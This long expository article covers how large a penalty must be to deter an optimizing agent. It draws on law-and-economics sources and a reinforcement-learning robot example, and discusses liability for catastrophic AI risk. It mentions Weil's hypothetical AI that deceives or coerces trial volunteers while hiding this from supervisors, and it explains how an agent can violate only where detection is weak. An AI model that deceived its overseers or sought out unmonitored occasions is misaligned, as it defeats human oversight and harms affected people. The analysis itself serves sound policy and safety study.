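# How large a penalty must be to stop an optimizing agent from taking forbidden actions

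## The choice a penalty is meant to change

Deterrence is the use of a threatened penalty to change what someone chooses to do. Legislators rely on it when they set fines, and programmers rely on something very similar when they train software by subtracting points for unwanted behavior. In both settings, how large the penalty must be depends on what the agent stands to gain and how often the enforcer catches it.

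### The basic inequality

Suppose a factory saves 100 each time it pours its waste into a river instead of paying a trucker to take it to a disposal site, and inspectors catch one discharge in ten. Over ten discharges, the factory saves 1,000 and pays the fine about once. A fine of 100, equal to the saving from one discharge, therefore leaves it about 900 ahead, and a fine of 500 leaves it about 500 ahead. The factory does better by hiring the trucker only if the fine is more than 1,000.

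The general rule needs three quantities. The gain, g, is what the agent gets from the forbidden action beyond its best permitted alternative. Here the best alternative is the truck, so the gain is the money saved. The penalty, F, is the loss that the enforcer imposes on detecting a violation. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the enforcer finds and punishes a given violation, so a discharge that inspectors notice and prosecutors then drop counts as undetected. Multiplying the last two gives the expected penalty, pF. An agent that violates can expect to come out ahead by g − pF, and it therefore complies when

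pF > g, or equivalently F > g/p.

With g = 100 and p = 0.1, the threshold is 1,000. In their economic survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) give the same condition from the violator's side: a person commits the act if and only if the gain exceeds the expected fine. They also assume that someone who is indifferent complies. Under that assumption, g/p is the minimum deterrent penalty, the smallest penalty at which the agent no longer prefers to violate.

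So far the factory has kept its saving even when caught. Courts often take the gain back before they add any penalty, a step that lawyers call disgorgement. The violator then enjoys the gain only when it escapes, which happens with probability 1 − p, and its expected advantage becomes (1 − p)g − pF. It complies when

F > g(1 − p)/p,

which in the example is 900. The two thresholds always differ by exactly g, because the total that a caught violator must hand over is the same 1,000 in both cases. Disgorgement with no penalty on top leaves the factory 90 ahead per discharge on average, and so gives it no reason to stop.

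| Detection probability | Penalty needed if the violator keeps a gain of 100 | Penalty needed if the enforcer first takes the gain back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 200 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 400 | 300 |
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |

Enforcers also sometimes penalize an agent that did not violate, which is called a false positive. False positives weaken deterrence because an agent that complies may be penalized anyway. If the enforcer penalizes a compliant factory with probability q, the factory loses qF on average by obeying, and it obeys only when (p − q)F > g. With q = 0.02, the threshold in the example rises from 1,000 to 1,250. Polinsky and Shavell derive an equivalent formula, in which wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both weaken deterrence.

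### Two kinds of optimizing agent

An optimizing agent takes whichever available action has the highest expected payoff. The usual example in economics is a profit-maximizing firm, though real firms only approximate this. The inequality also assumes that the firm is risk neutral, meaning it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to losing 100 for certain. Many people are averse to risk, and Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out in *Public Enforcement of Law* that a smaller fine is enough to deter them.

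The other example is a program that steers a delivery robot around a warehouse and is trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software improves by trial and error. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and then receives a number called the reward, which is positive when a parcel arrives and negative when something goes wrong. The program's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. The return is the total reward a policy earns over time, and training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return.

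Now let the robot have a short cut across a walkway reserved for people. Crossing adds 100 to the return, and a floor sensor registers one crossing in ten and subtracts F from the reward. The arithmetic is the factory's arithmetic, and F must again exceed 1,000. Risk neutrality even comes for free here, because the standard training objective is the expected return and nothing else. (Researchers can also keep violations out of the reward and give them a separate budget, in what they call a constrained Markov decision process.)

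A factory manager can read the statute and work out pF without ever dumping anything. But in the basic setup, the program learns only from the rewards that followed its earlier actions, so it has to cross the walkway and incur the penalty before the penalty can affect its policy.

Timing matters as well. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the successive rewards, the return is

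R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all future rewards count equally. A penalty that arrives k steps after the gain is multiplied by γᵏ, so the condition for compliance becomes F > g/(pγᵏ). If γ is 0.9 and the sensor's report takes ten steps to arrive, the penalty has about 35 percent of its nominal weight, and the threshold rises from 1,000 to roughly 2,870. At γ = 0, no late penalty works, whatever its size. Firms discount too, since a fine due in five years costs less than the same fine today.

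### Bentham's rules

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out most of this reasoning in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which gives thirteen rules for fitting punishments to offenses. Rule 1 states that the punishment must at least outweigh the profit of the offense, which is the inequality for certain punishment. Rule 7 adds that the punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty", and Rule 8 that it must also grow with delay. Together, these three rules express the condition F > g/(pγᵏ) in words. Rule 5 sets an upper limit, stating that punishment should never exceed what the other rules require.

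A companion work, *The Rationale of Punishment*, gives an example in which a crime yields £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two. A £10 punishment then deters the offender no more than a certain loss of £5, so the legislator has to raise it to £20. The same passage already makes the point about disgorgement, that taking away the fruits of a crime would be enough if it never failed, but offenders always have some chance of escape. It is uncertain how much of the wording is Bentham's own. *Bentham’s Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (Sverdlik, 2025) traces the book to manuscripts that Bentham wrote mostly between 1776 and 1778. His disciple Étienne Dumont edited them and published them in French in 1811, and Richard Smith translated part of that version back into English for the 1830 edition. The rules themselves are more reliably Bentham's, since he saw the 1789 book into print.

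Rule 9 deals with habitual offenders. Bentham's example is the coiner of false money, who has probably struck many coins for each one that leads to an arrest. If the court punishes only the coin it knows about, coining remains profitable, so the penalty must also outweigh the profit from the unpunished offenses. For a steady offender, this is largely the same increase that Rule 7 requires. An agent that is caught one time in ten commits about ten violations per arrest, and if each is worth 100, the total gain is 1,000, which is g/p. A legislator who applied both rules in full would therefore count the undetected offenses twice.

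Bentham knew the objection that people acting from passion do not calculate. He answered that everyone calculates, some more exactly than others, and that people driven by the desire for money are the most likely to do so. This was a guess, plausible for factories but weaker for drunken brawls. As Sverdlik notes, Bentham had no data on how much crime any type of punishment prevents. Economists then largely left the subject alone until 1968, when Gary Becker restated it as a formal model.

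### Pricing an act and forbidding it

*The Rationale of Punishment* criticizes the Anglo-Saxon laws that put a price on killing: 200 shillings for a peasant, six times as much for a nobleman, and thirty-six times as much for the king. Anyone who valued a death at more than the price could pay and go ahead. That is plainly a defect in a law against murder, but a sensible lawmaker would want to leave people that choice for other acts. *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System* (De Geest, 2014) gives the examples of pollution and speeding, which do more harm than good on some occasions and more good than harm on others. De Geest credits the best-known version of this distinction to the legal economist Robert Cooter, whose *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) is named after it. A price makes wrongdoers pay for the harm they do and leaves the decision to them, while a sanction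 backs a prohibition and is meant to stop everyone from doing the act.

Pricing an act and preventing it require different fines. To price an act, the enforcer sets the expected fine equal to the harm, h, so the fine is F = h/p, where p is the probability of catching the act. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, an act does $1,000 of harm and is caught 25 percent of the time, so the right fine is $4,000. A firm that gains $1,500 from the act will still commit it and pay $1,000 on average. This is the intended result, because the firm's gain exceeds the harm. To stop that firm, the enforcer needs a fine above $6,000. To stop every firm, the fine must exceed the largest gain any of them could make, divided by p.

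Legal scholars call this second aim "complete deterrence" and distinguish it from "optimal deterrence," which allows worthwhile violations. Prohibition needs the larger penalty only where someone's gain exceeds the harm. If the act could never earn anyone more than $1,000, the $4,000 price would already stop everybody. *The Equipoise Effect*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, cites a case where the gain did exceed the harm, a water dispute in which Nebraska's profits were probably several times Kansas's losses. The Supreme Court awarded Kansas damages for its harm plus a partial disgorgement of about half that amount, and the total was still well below Nebraska's profits.

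Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argues that a court enforcing a prohibition should calculate damages starting from the wrongdoer's gain, not the victim's loss. If enforcement never fails, damages equal to the gain leave the wrongdoer indifferent, and anything higher deters. Cooter also gives reasons to forbid an act even when pricing it might seem more flexible. The law could let people take their neighbor's golf clubs and pay compensation, but a sale establishes the clubs' value to their owner far more cheaply than a trial does. And there is no correct price for some losses, such as the death of a child, because no sum would leave the victim's family indifferent.

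Setting the penalty slightly too low also has worse consequences under a flat prohibition. If the $4,000 fine is mistakenly set at $3,900, the expected fine drops to $975, and the only additional violators are firms that gain between $975 and $1,000, each of which does at most $25 more harm than good. Under a flat prohibition, a firm that gains $1,500 never commits the act when the fine is $6,100, but commits it at every opportunity when the fine is $5,900. Bentham also recognized that a punishment smaller than the profit inflicts pain for nothing.

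Setting a fine well above the threshold leaves room for error, but it is expensive if the enforcer sometimes fines compliant firms. Polinsky and Shavell observe that when a firm can escape the fine altogether by meeting a standard, any larger fine secures compliance just as well. Cooter adds that the expected cost of an act jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden, and a big enough jump can deter violations even when enforcement is quite faulty. A fine of $15,000 would stop the $1,500 firm even if detection fell from 25 percent to just over 10. But if the enforcer wrongly fines 2 percent of compliant firms, a $4,000 fine costs each of them $80 on average and a $15,000 fine costs them $300, and some will spend heavily on needless precautions to stay clear of the line.

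### What the inequality takes for granted

The calculation rests on five assumptions. First, the agent knows p. This matters because, as Bentham held, only the punishment an agent expects can deter it. Second, p stays fixed when F rises, although a larger fine gives violators more reason to hide and may make juries less willing to convict. Third, the enforcer can set F as high as g/p requires, which a statutory maximum may prevent. Fourth, the agent can pay the fine. A firm with assets of 300 can lose at most 300, so at a detection rate of one in ten its expected penalty is never more than 30, however large the statutory fine. Fifth, the rule is clear enough for the agent and the enforcer to agree on which acts break it. Cooter uses a similar list (no court errors, and actors who are rational, informed and solvent) and calls such conditions unrealistic but useful for analysis. The third and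 fourth assumptions are mainly a problem for fining firms, because a programmer can in principle subtract any number from a reward and a program cannot go bankrupt. The other three can fail for both firms and programs.

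## How large a fine must be, and what limits it

Bentham advised legislators to raise the punishment wherever detection was poor, and he took the quality of detection as given. But governments can pay for more or fewer inspectors, so they choose p as well as F. The economist Gary Becker modeled both choices together in 1968, and much of the later work on the size of fines either extends his model or disputes one of its conclusions.

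### Becker's model

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article, starts with the offender. A person commits an offense if it offers more expected utility than any other use of the same time and resources. (Utility is the economist's measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone.) If the offense brings in Y, and U is the person's utility function, its expected utility is

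pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y).

A rise in either p or F lowers this sum. For a risk-neutral person, utility is just the amount of money, so the sum becomes Y − pF, which is the factory manager's calculation. Adding up everyone's choices gives the supply of offenses, O, which is the number people commit at each combination of p and F. Other things also shift the supply, such as wages in lawful work.

Becker then writes down what offenses cost society:

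L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpFO.

D is the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with p and with the number of offenses. In the United States in 1965, this cost was about $2,000 per arrest for the major felonies. The last term is society's loss from punishment. A fraction p of the O offenses ends in punishment, each punished offender loses F, and b converts that private loss into a loss for society. For fines, b is about zero, because the money only changes hands. For prison, b is greater than one, because the prisoner loses earnings and freedom and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

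If stopping offenses were the only aim, the enforcer could raise p close to 1, set F above the gain and reduce offenses almost at will. Becker rejects that aim because of its cost, and asks how many offenses a society should allow. His answer is zero in one special case, when every offense causes more harm than gain and catching and punishing offenders costs nothing.

Becker accepts Bentham's advice that a less certain punishment should be harsher, provided p is fixed. But when the enforcer chooses both p and the severity of the punishment, a more harmful offense justifies raising both. American figures for 1960 roughly fit this, since more serious felonies tended to have both longer prison terms and higher conviction rates.

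### Fines based on harm and fines based on gain

Suppose for now that p is fixed at one in ten. Five factories can each dump a load of waste that does 600 of harm. Dumping would save them 100, 300, 500, 900 and 2,000, so the harm exceeds the gain for only the first three.

To price the act, the enforcer sets the fine at F = h/p = 6,000, so that a factory dumps only when its saving exceeds the harm. To forbid it, the enforcer uses the largest saving, g = 2,000, and sets F = g/p = 20,000.

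| Fine | Expected fine | Factories that dump | Total savings | Total harm | Savings minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | All five | 3,800 | 3,000 | 800 |
| 6,000 (harm divided by p) | 600 | Those saving 900 and 2,000 | 2,900 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 7,600 (average gain divided by p) | 760 | Those saving 900 and 2,000 | 2,900 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 20,000 (largest gain divided by p) | 2,000 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

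The third row shows that a fine based on the average saving doesn't deter every factory. Each factory compares the expected fine with its own saving, and two of them save more than the average of 760. Those two account for three quarters of the total savings. The shortfall grows when savings are more unequal. If the largest saving were 20,000 instead of 2,000, the average-based fine would be 43,600, but that factory would keep dumping until the fine reached 200,000.

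A court that can measure each violator's gain after the fact can instead fine each one its own g/p. The firm that saves least would then face a fine of 1,000 and the firm that saves most a fine of 20,000, and all five would comply. A flat fine avoids the measurement, but whoever sets it has to guess the largest gain any firm might make, including firms the enforcer has never heard of.

Pricing takes less information, because when the state fines everyone who causes harm, it only has to know the size of the harm (Polinsky and Shavell). Becker saw this as a way around a dispute over antitrust law. Most economists thought that agreements to restrain trade did more harm than good, while critics such as Joseph Schumpeter thought that some of them raised economic welfare. If the fine covers the harm, nobody has to settle the dispute in advance. If the majority is right, no agreement is worth its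 fine, and if Schumpeter is right, the useful agreements continue and pay for the damage. The fine should also cover the enforcer's expenses. Polinsky and Shavell show that if collecting a fine costs k, the right fine is h/p + k.

All of this assumes that the violator's gain counts as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted this and asked what evidence there was that society places any value on the satisfaction a person gets from murder or arson. If the savings in the table don't count, only the harm column matters, and the fine of 20,000 is the best of the four. Polinsky and Shavell accept the point and say that leaving gains out would call for higher sanctions and possibly complete deterrence. The choice between h/p and g/p therefore depends on whether the gain from the act should count, a judgment that the model takes as an input.

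### Cutting detection and raising the fine

In Becker's loss function, a fine costs society nothing but detection costs money, so a government should set the fine as high as it can and use as little detection as it can. Polinsky and Shavell extend their example of a $4,000 fine with detection at 25 percent. Raising the fine to $10,000 and cutting detection to 10 percent leaves the expected fine at $1,000, so behavior stays the same and the government needs fewer inspectors. The government can then raise the fine and cut detection again. For the five factories, a fine of 20,000 with one in ten caught deters exactly as well as 200,000 with one in a hundred, or 2 million with one in a thousand.

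*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) gives a short proof of this. Suppose the best fine were less than the offender's whole wealth. The government could then raise the fine to equal that wealth and lower p to keep pF unchanged. The number of offenses would stay the same and enforcement would cost less, so the original fine cannot have been the best. *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) calls this result the Becker proposition and quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's summary of its extreme form, "hang offenders with probability zero".

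Becker thought that English-speaking countries tended to combine severe punishments with a low chance of capture in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Modern governments mostly don't do this. In 1995 the American tax authority audited 1.7 percent of individual returns and usually added a 20 percent penalty, so by Polinsky and Shavell's calculation a tax evader could expect to pay about two cents for each dollar evaded. At that audit rate, a caught evader would have to owe about $59 per dollar evaded before evasion stopped being profitable. Economists have offered several reasons why a government might not want fines that large.

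One argument against the maximum fine is that people are risk averse. Suppose a person has wealth of 10,000 and utility equal to the square root of wealth, a common way to represent risk aversion. A fine of 1,900 with a one-in-two chance of detection lowers expected utility by 5. A fine of 10,000, all the person has, with a one-in-twenty chance also lowers it by 5, so it deters equally well. But the average payment per offense falls from 950 to 500, and taxpayers have to make up the other 450. If that exceeds what the government saves on inspectors, moving to the maximum fine is a mistake. This is a good argument against very high prices, but it has much less force against very high penalties for breaking a prohibition, because if everyone obeys and courts make no mistakes, nobody pays the fine or bears the risk. Polinsky and Shavell find that when people can escape the fine by meeting a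 standard, the maximum fine is best even if they are risk averse.

For people who enjoy risk, a larger fine can fail to make up for a lower chance of punishment. If someone with wealth of 100 has a utility equal to the square of wealth, a one-in-two chance of a fine of 20 lowers expected utility by 1,800, while a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 100 lowers it by only 1,000. The expected fine is 10 in both cases, but the rare, heavy fine deters less. Becker suspected that many offenders enjoyed risk, since early studies of American felonies found that conviction rates had more effect than sentences.

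Both arguments use expected utility theory, which many experiments contradict. Dhami and al-Nowaihi therefore rework the problem with two rival theories. In rank-dependent utility, people distort probabilities. In cumulative prospect theory, they also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more than gains. The Becker proposition holds in both theories. However, the model allows fines of any size, even infinite, and real offenders have limited money.

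That limit sets a minimum probability of detection. If a factory owns 50,000 and would gain 2,000 by dumping, the government can raise the fine to 50,000 and cut detection to 4 percent, but no further. When a richer and a poorer group face the same detection probability, Polinsky and Shavell (1984) find that the best policy fines the poorer group everything it has, and the richer group more than that but not necessarily everything. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) finds that the best fine may well be below the wealth of most people. These results depend on the court being able to see what people own. Friehe and Tabbach (2021) find that when it cannot, the policy must give rich offenders a reason not to pose as poor ones, so the total punishment must not increase with wealth.

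False positives can make a large fine harmful to factories that obey the rule. Suppose the enforcer fines 10 percent of factories that dump and 2 percent of factories that do not. Dumping then raises the chance of a fine by 8 percentage points, so the fine must be 25,000 to deter a factory that would gain 2,000 by dumping. A clean factory loses 500 on average. Suppose the enforcer then cuts inspections to a tenth and raises the fine to 250,000. If the false positives came from careless inspectors, they also fall to a tenth, and a clean factory still loses 500 on average. But if they came from neighbors' false complaints, which affect clean and dumping factories equally, they stay at 2 percent, and a clean factory's average loss rises to 5,000, which is more than the gain from dumping.

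Polinsky and Shavell's formula covers only the careless inspectors, because in their model mistakes happen after the enforcer has picked someone out. They find that the maximum fine is still best for risk-neutral people. For risk-averse people it may be far too high, because those who obey the law usually outnumber those who break it and can also be fined by mistake. In Rasmusen's (1995) model, the main social harm from punishment is false convictions, which courts can reduce by taking more care. This harm keeps the best penalty below the maximum.

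Firms near the line between lawful and unlawful conduct also react to the chance of error. Suppose a factory must treat its waste to a standard of 100 units, each unit costs $1, and the regulator's meter has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. If failing the test costs $1,000 on average, the factory minimizes its total cost by treating to about 115 units. If failing costs $10,000, it treats to about 118. Polinsky and Shavell credit Richard Craswell and John Calfee with showing in 1986 that such errors often lead people to take too much care. Some will give up a lawful activity entirely. This waste depends on the expected fine, pF, so halving p and doubling F does not increase it for a risk-neutral factory. The risk of such waste is a reason not to set pF far above the gain as a safety margin.

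Dhami and al-Nowaihi list further objections from the literature, including public refusal to accept very harsh punishments and the temptation for enforcers to take bribes. In practice, the same patrol also often looks for many offenses at once. A police officer beside a road may catch litterers as well as speeders, so the government cannot cut detection for littering alone. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the probability of detection, p, has to be high enough to control the worst offenses, and that at that level the fines for minor ones can stay well below the maximum.

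### When a small offense carries the maximum penalty

Stigler's more direct reason for keeping penalties for minor offenses low was that offenders need an incentive not to commit larger ones. He wrote that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If minor assault and murder are both punished by execution, someone who has decided on assault has no legal incentive to stop there. Stigler called this missing incentive marginal deterrence, meaning the extra penalty an offender risks by choosing the larger offense.

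To see the effect in numbers, suppose that the maximum fine is 50,000, that inspectors catch one factory in ten, and that the government charges the maximum for any dumping at all. The expected fine is then 5,000 for a small load and 5,000 for a large one. A factory that would save 6,000 by dumping a small load and 9,000 by dumping a large one comes out 1,000 ahead with the small load and 4,000 ahead with the large one. It dumps the large one. If the government lowers the fine for small loads to 15,000, the small load leaves the factory 4,500 ahead, and it now prefers the lesser offense. In general, an undeterred offender chooses the smaller offense when

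p(F₂ − F₁) > g₂ − g₁,

where 1 marks the small offense and 2 the large one. In the example, the left side is 3,500 and the right side is 3,000.

Under the lower fine, some factories that would save between 1,500 and 5,000 by dumping a small load will stop complying. Polinsky and Shavell describe this as a conflict between marginal deterrence and deterrence in general. The government can avoid it by putting more effort into detecting the larger offense, as police do when a kidnapping ends in murder. In the example, both fines can stay at 50,000 if inspectors catch more than 16 percent of the large loads.

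Stigler noticed that the number of offenses matters too. If the chance of conviction is one in ten for each theft, someone who commits ten thefts of $500 has a 65 percent chance of at least one conviction, while someone who steals the same $5,000 at once has a 10 percent chance. If all thefts carry the same penalty, a thief does better by committing one large theft. Stigler therefore argued that expected penalties should rise with expected gains, so that a larger offense never brings a larger net profit. Fines based on harm have this property automatically. If each gallon of waste does $100 of harm, a polluter whose expected fine equals the harm faces $100 for one gallon and $500 for five.

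None of this matters if the penalty exceeds every possible gain, because then nobody commits either offense. But an enforcer who sets the same maximum penalty for every offense, hoping to deter them all, assumes that no one will gain more than expected or break the rule by accident. An agent that has already incurred the maximum penalty faces no additional penalty for further offenses.

### Offenders who cannot pay

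The factory that saves 2,000 by dumping complies only if it faces a fine of at least 20,000. If it can pay no more than 15,000, then a fine of 20,000 or of 20 million has the same expected cost, 1,500, and the factory dumps. More generally, when an agent's assets, A, are less than g/p, no fine deters it. (If the gain itself is money that the court can seize, it counts toward A, so this factory would need 18,000 of its own.)

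Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay a judgment in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a model of accidents to study how this affects incentives when the potential injurer owns less than the harm. For example, a firm might have a 10 percent chance of causing $1 million of damage and be able to reduce that chance to 5 percent by spending $30,000. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents $50,000 of expected harm. But if the firm owns only $400,000, the precaution saves it just $20,000 in expected payments, so it does not take it. The firm would need at least $600,000 in assets to justify the spending. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) adds that such parties also take up harmful activities too often, because they do not expect to pay for all the harm.

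One remedy is to catch more offenders. The factory with 15,000 would comply if p rose to about 13.4 percent. Another remedy is to penalize the dangerous act without waiting for harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If enforcement is certain, a $10 million fine for a rupture and a $1 million fine for using the tank have the same expected cost to an owner who can pay either. An owner with $2 million can pay only the smaller fine in full, so only that fine works as intended.

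When an employee breaks the rule and cannot pay the fine, the employer can be made to pay it. A company can avoid some of this liability by moving its risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. People who have no money can still be imprisoned, but because prison is costly, Polinsky and Shavell recommend it only after fines have taken everything the offender owns. Becker reached a similar view and cited a study in which about half of the people convicted of misdemeanors could not pay their fines.

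Governments can also bar firms from a risky activity unless they have enough assets or insurance. Shavell's 2005 article finds that both requirements can improve incentives, but a minimum asset rule may shut out small firms whose activity is worth more than its risks. Compulsory insurance helps when the insurer can see how careful the firm is and set the premium to match. If the insurer can't see this, the firm pays the same premium however careful it is, and insurance makes it less careful.

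### Harm that no one can pay for

These remedies work least well when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose a product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the harm would be $10 trillion and the expected harm is $1 billion. A company with $50 billion in assets and insurance can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is $5 million, or half a percent of the expected harm. It would also pay no more for killing ten million people than for killing one million. For a disaster that ends humanity or destroys the courts, the expected payment is zero whatever the law prescribes, because no one could sue afterwards. The minimum deterrent penalty, g/p, then has no finite value, because p is zero.

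Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, believes that developers gain from making AI systems more capable while most of the risk falls on other people. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in disasters too large for compensation. He proposes collecting the money before such a disaster happens. When an AI system does limited damage in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to cover the disaster that did not happen.

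His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, and deceives or coerces people into taking part without telling its supervisors. Some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but the developers released the system without knowing that its misconduct would stay so limited. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, proposes that each plaintiff receive punitive damages of

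S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the harm from disasters too large to compensate that was expected when the developer decided to train or release the system. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so C_P/C_T is the plaintiff's share of that total. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the larger danger. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, E_P is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms. If N is $1 billion, C_P is $2 million, C_T is $100 million and E_P/E_A is 1.5, the punitive award is $1 billion × 0.02 × 1.5, or $30 million. A plaintiff whose injury had no connection with the larger danger would receive no punitive damages.

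The weighting is meant to reward precautions that reduce the risk of disaster. A developer that makes minor accidents rarer without changing that risk pays less in ordinary compensation, but its expected punitive damages stay the same. Reducing the risk of disaster lowers those damages even if minor accidents continue.

The amounts can be very large. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines an AI system with the same risk of a million deaths as the product above, plus a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The expected harm from the first risk is $1 billion. The expected harm from the second is about $80 billion, at $10 million per life and counting only the eight billion people now alive. Weil says the largest insurance policies currently cover around $10 billion.

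No one can collect until a near miss happens, which is another limit. Suppose that N is $1 billion and that the developer expected a 10 percent chance of an accident doing $100 million of compensable harm. C_T is then $10 million, and if the accident occurs, the formula yields punitive damages of $10 billion. This is Becker's h/p, with N as the harm and the chance of a near miss as p. At a 1 percent chance, the bill would be $100 billion, and the developer might well be judgment proof again. Weil suggests in the same post that courts could estimate C_T from the harm the system has actually done. In the 10 percent case, that would make C_T $100 million and the punitive damages $1 billion, so the developer would expect to pay only $100 million for a risk worth $1 billion.

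Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the scheme would not work for disasters that are unlikely to give any warning. Readers of his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised a related worry, that developers would work to prevent embarrassing small incidents and leave the large risk in place. Weil agreed that this could happen and said it was why the formula should weight elasticity heavily. That weighting helps as long as some small incidents still occur, but a developer that eliminated them all would pay no punitive damages, however dangerous its system remained.

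N is also hard to estimate. Weil proposes listing the ways a system could cause a disaster, then testing how likely it is to be capable of each one and to act on that capability. The sum would be a lower bound. A jury would hear experts from both sides and choose a figure that a reasonable developer could have reached before the accident. He argues that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err high or low, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average. This is right for a risk-neutral developer, but experts disagree deeply about the chance of disaster, and N changes in proportion to it. Raising the estimated chance of extinction from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 raises that part of N from $80 billion to $8 trillion.

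American law would have to change as well. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits their ratio to ordinary damages, and no precedent bases them on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. A statute could also require developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase, so that a company could not train or release a system until an insurer agreed to cover it. This would give some protection against a developer that underestimates the danger or expects no near misses, because the insurer would make its own assessment.

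Legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others. In the AXRP interview, he adds that liability does not require the government to know which precautions work, and that even the leading developers do not yet know how to build safe systems. He accepts that companies might move to countries with weaker laws, and that the threat of damages would have little effect on governments that build or use AI themselves, because officials respond more to political incentives than financial ones.

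## Detection that varies, is misjudged or can be avoided

To set a penalty at g/p, an enforcer needs an estimate of p, which is usually an average over many violations. The average is good enough if the agent can't tell when or where detection is less likely. But a factory manager may know that few inspectors work at night, and a warehouse robot can learn which stretch of floor has no sensor.

### Choosing when to violate

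A penalty based on the average detection rate can be too small if an agent can choose when to violate. Suppose a factory gains 10 from each violation, the penalty is 60, and inspectors catch 35 percent of violations by day and 5 percent by night. Half of the factory's opportunities come by day and half by night. If it always violated, inspectors would catch 20 percent of violations on average, the expected penalty would be 12, and the factory would lose 200 over 100 opportunities. But it can comply by day, when the expected penalty is 21, and violate only at night, when it is 3, for a net gain of 350. A penalty above 50 would be enough if the detection rate were always 20 percent, but stopping the night violations takes a penalty above 10/0.05 = 200, four times as high.

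If s stands for the occasion, an agent that can pick and choose complies everywhere only if

F > g(s)/p(s) for every s.

The occasion with the highest ratio of gain to detection probability therefore determines the required penalty. As the lowest p approaches zero, that penalty grows without limit, and where detection is impossible, no finite penalty works.

The probability of detection, p, usually takes more than two values. Suppose it is spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent, so that the average is still 20 percent. The factory then breaks the rule whenever p is below 10/F.

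| Penalty | Factory violates when p is below | Violations per 1,000 opportunities | Violations caught per 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.7% | 417 | 35 |
| 200 | 5% | 125 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 25 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.001 |

Each increase in the penalty removes some violations, but the ones that remain are the hardest to catch. Raising the penalty from 60 to 200 reduces violations by 70 percent and the cases that reach the enforcer by 91 percent. An enforcer who judges the policy by the number of cases received will therefore overestimate its effect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin makes a related point in *Deterrence*. Arrests per reported crime measure the risk of the crimes people committed and leave out the opportunities they passed up as too dangerous.

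Spreading detection more evenly can remove the need for a larger penalty. If the enforcer in the first example moved some inspectors to the night shift, so that they caught 17 percent of violations at all hours, the existing penalty of 60 would be enough, even though the average detection rate would be lower than before.

Police often concentrate their patrols on a few places, so street crime can be used to test whether people behave like this factory. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomized experiment in which some of these "hot spots" got about twice as much patrolling as others, and calls about crime fell by between 6 and 13 percent. If offenders had moved to wherever the police were not, crime would have risen on nearby streets. Nagin cites a review by Anthony Braga of nine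 such evaluations. Seven found significant reductions in crime, and none found that much of it had moved to the surrounding streets, some of which became safer. So these offenders were less flexible than the factory, perhaps because an opportunity on one corner often has no equivalent on the next. A firm that schedules its own discharges and a program that has tried every route through the warehouse both have more freedom to avoid detection.

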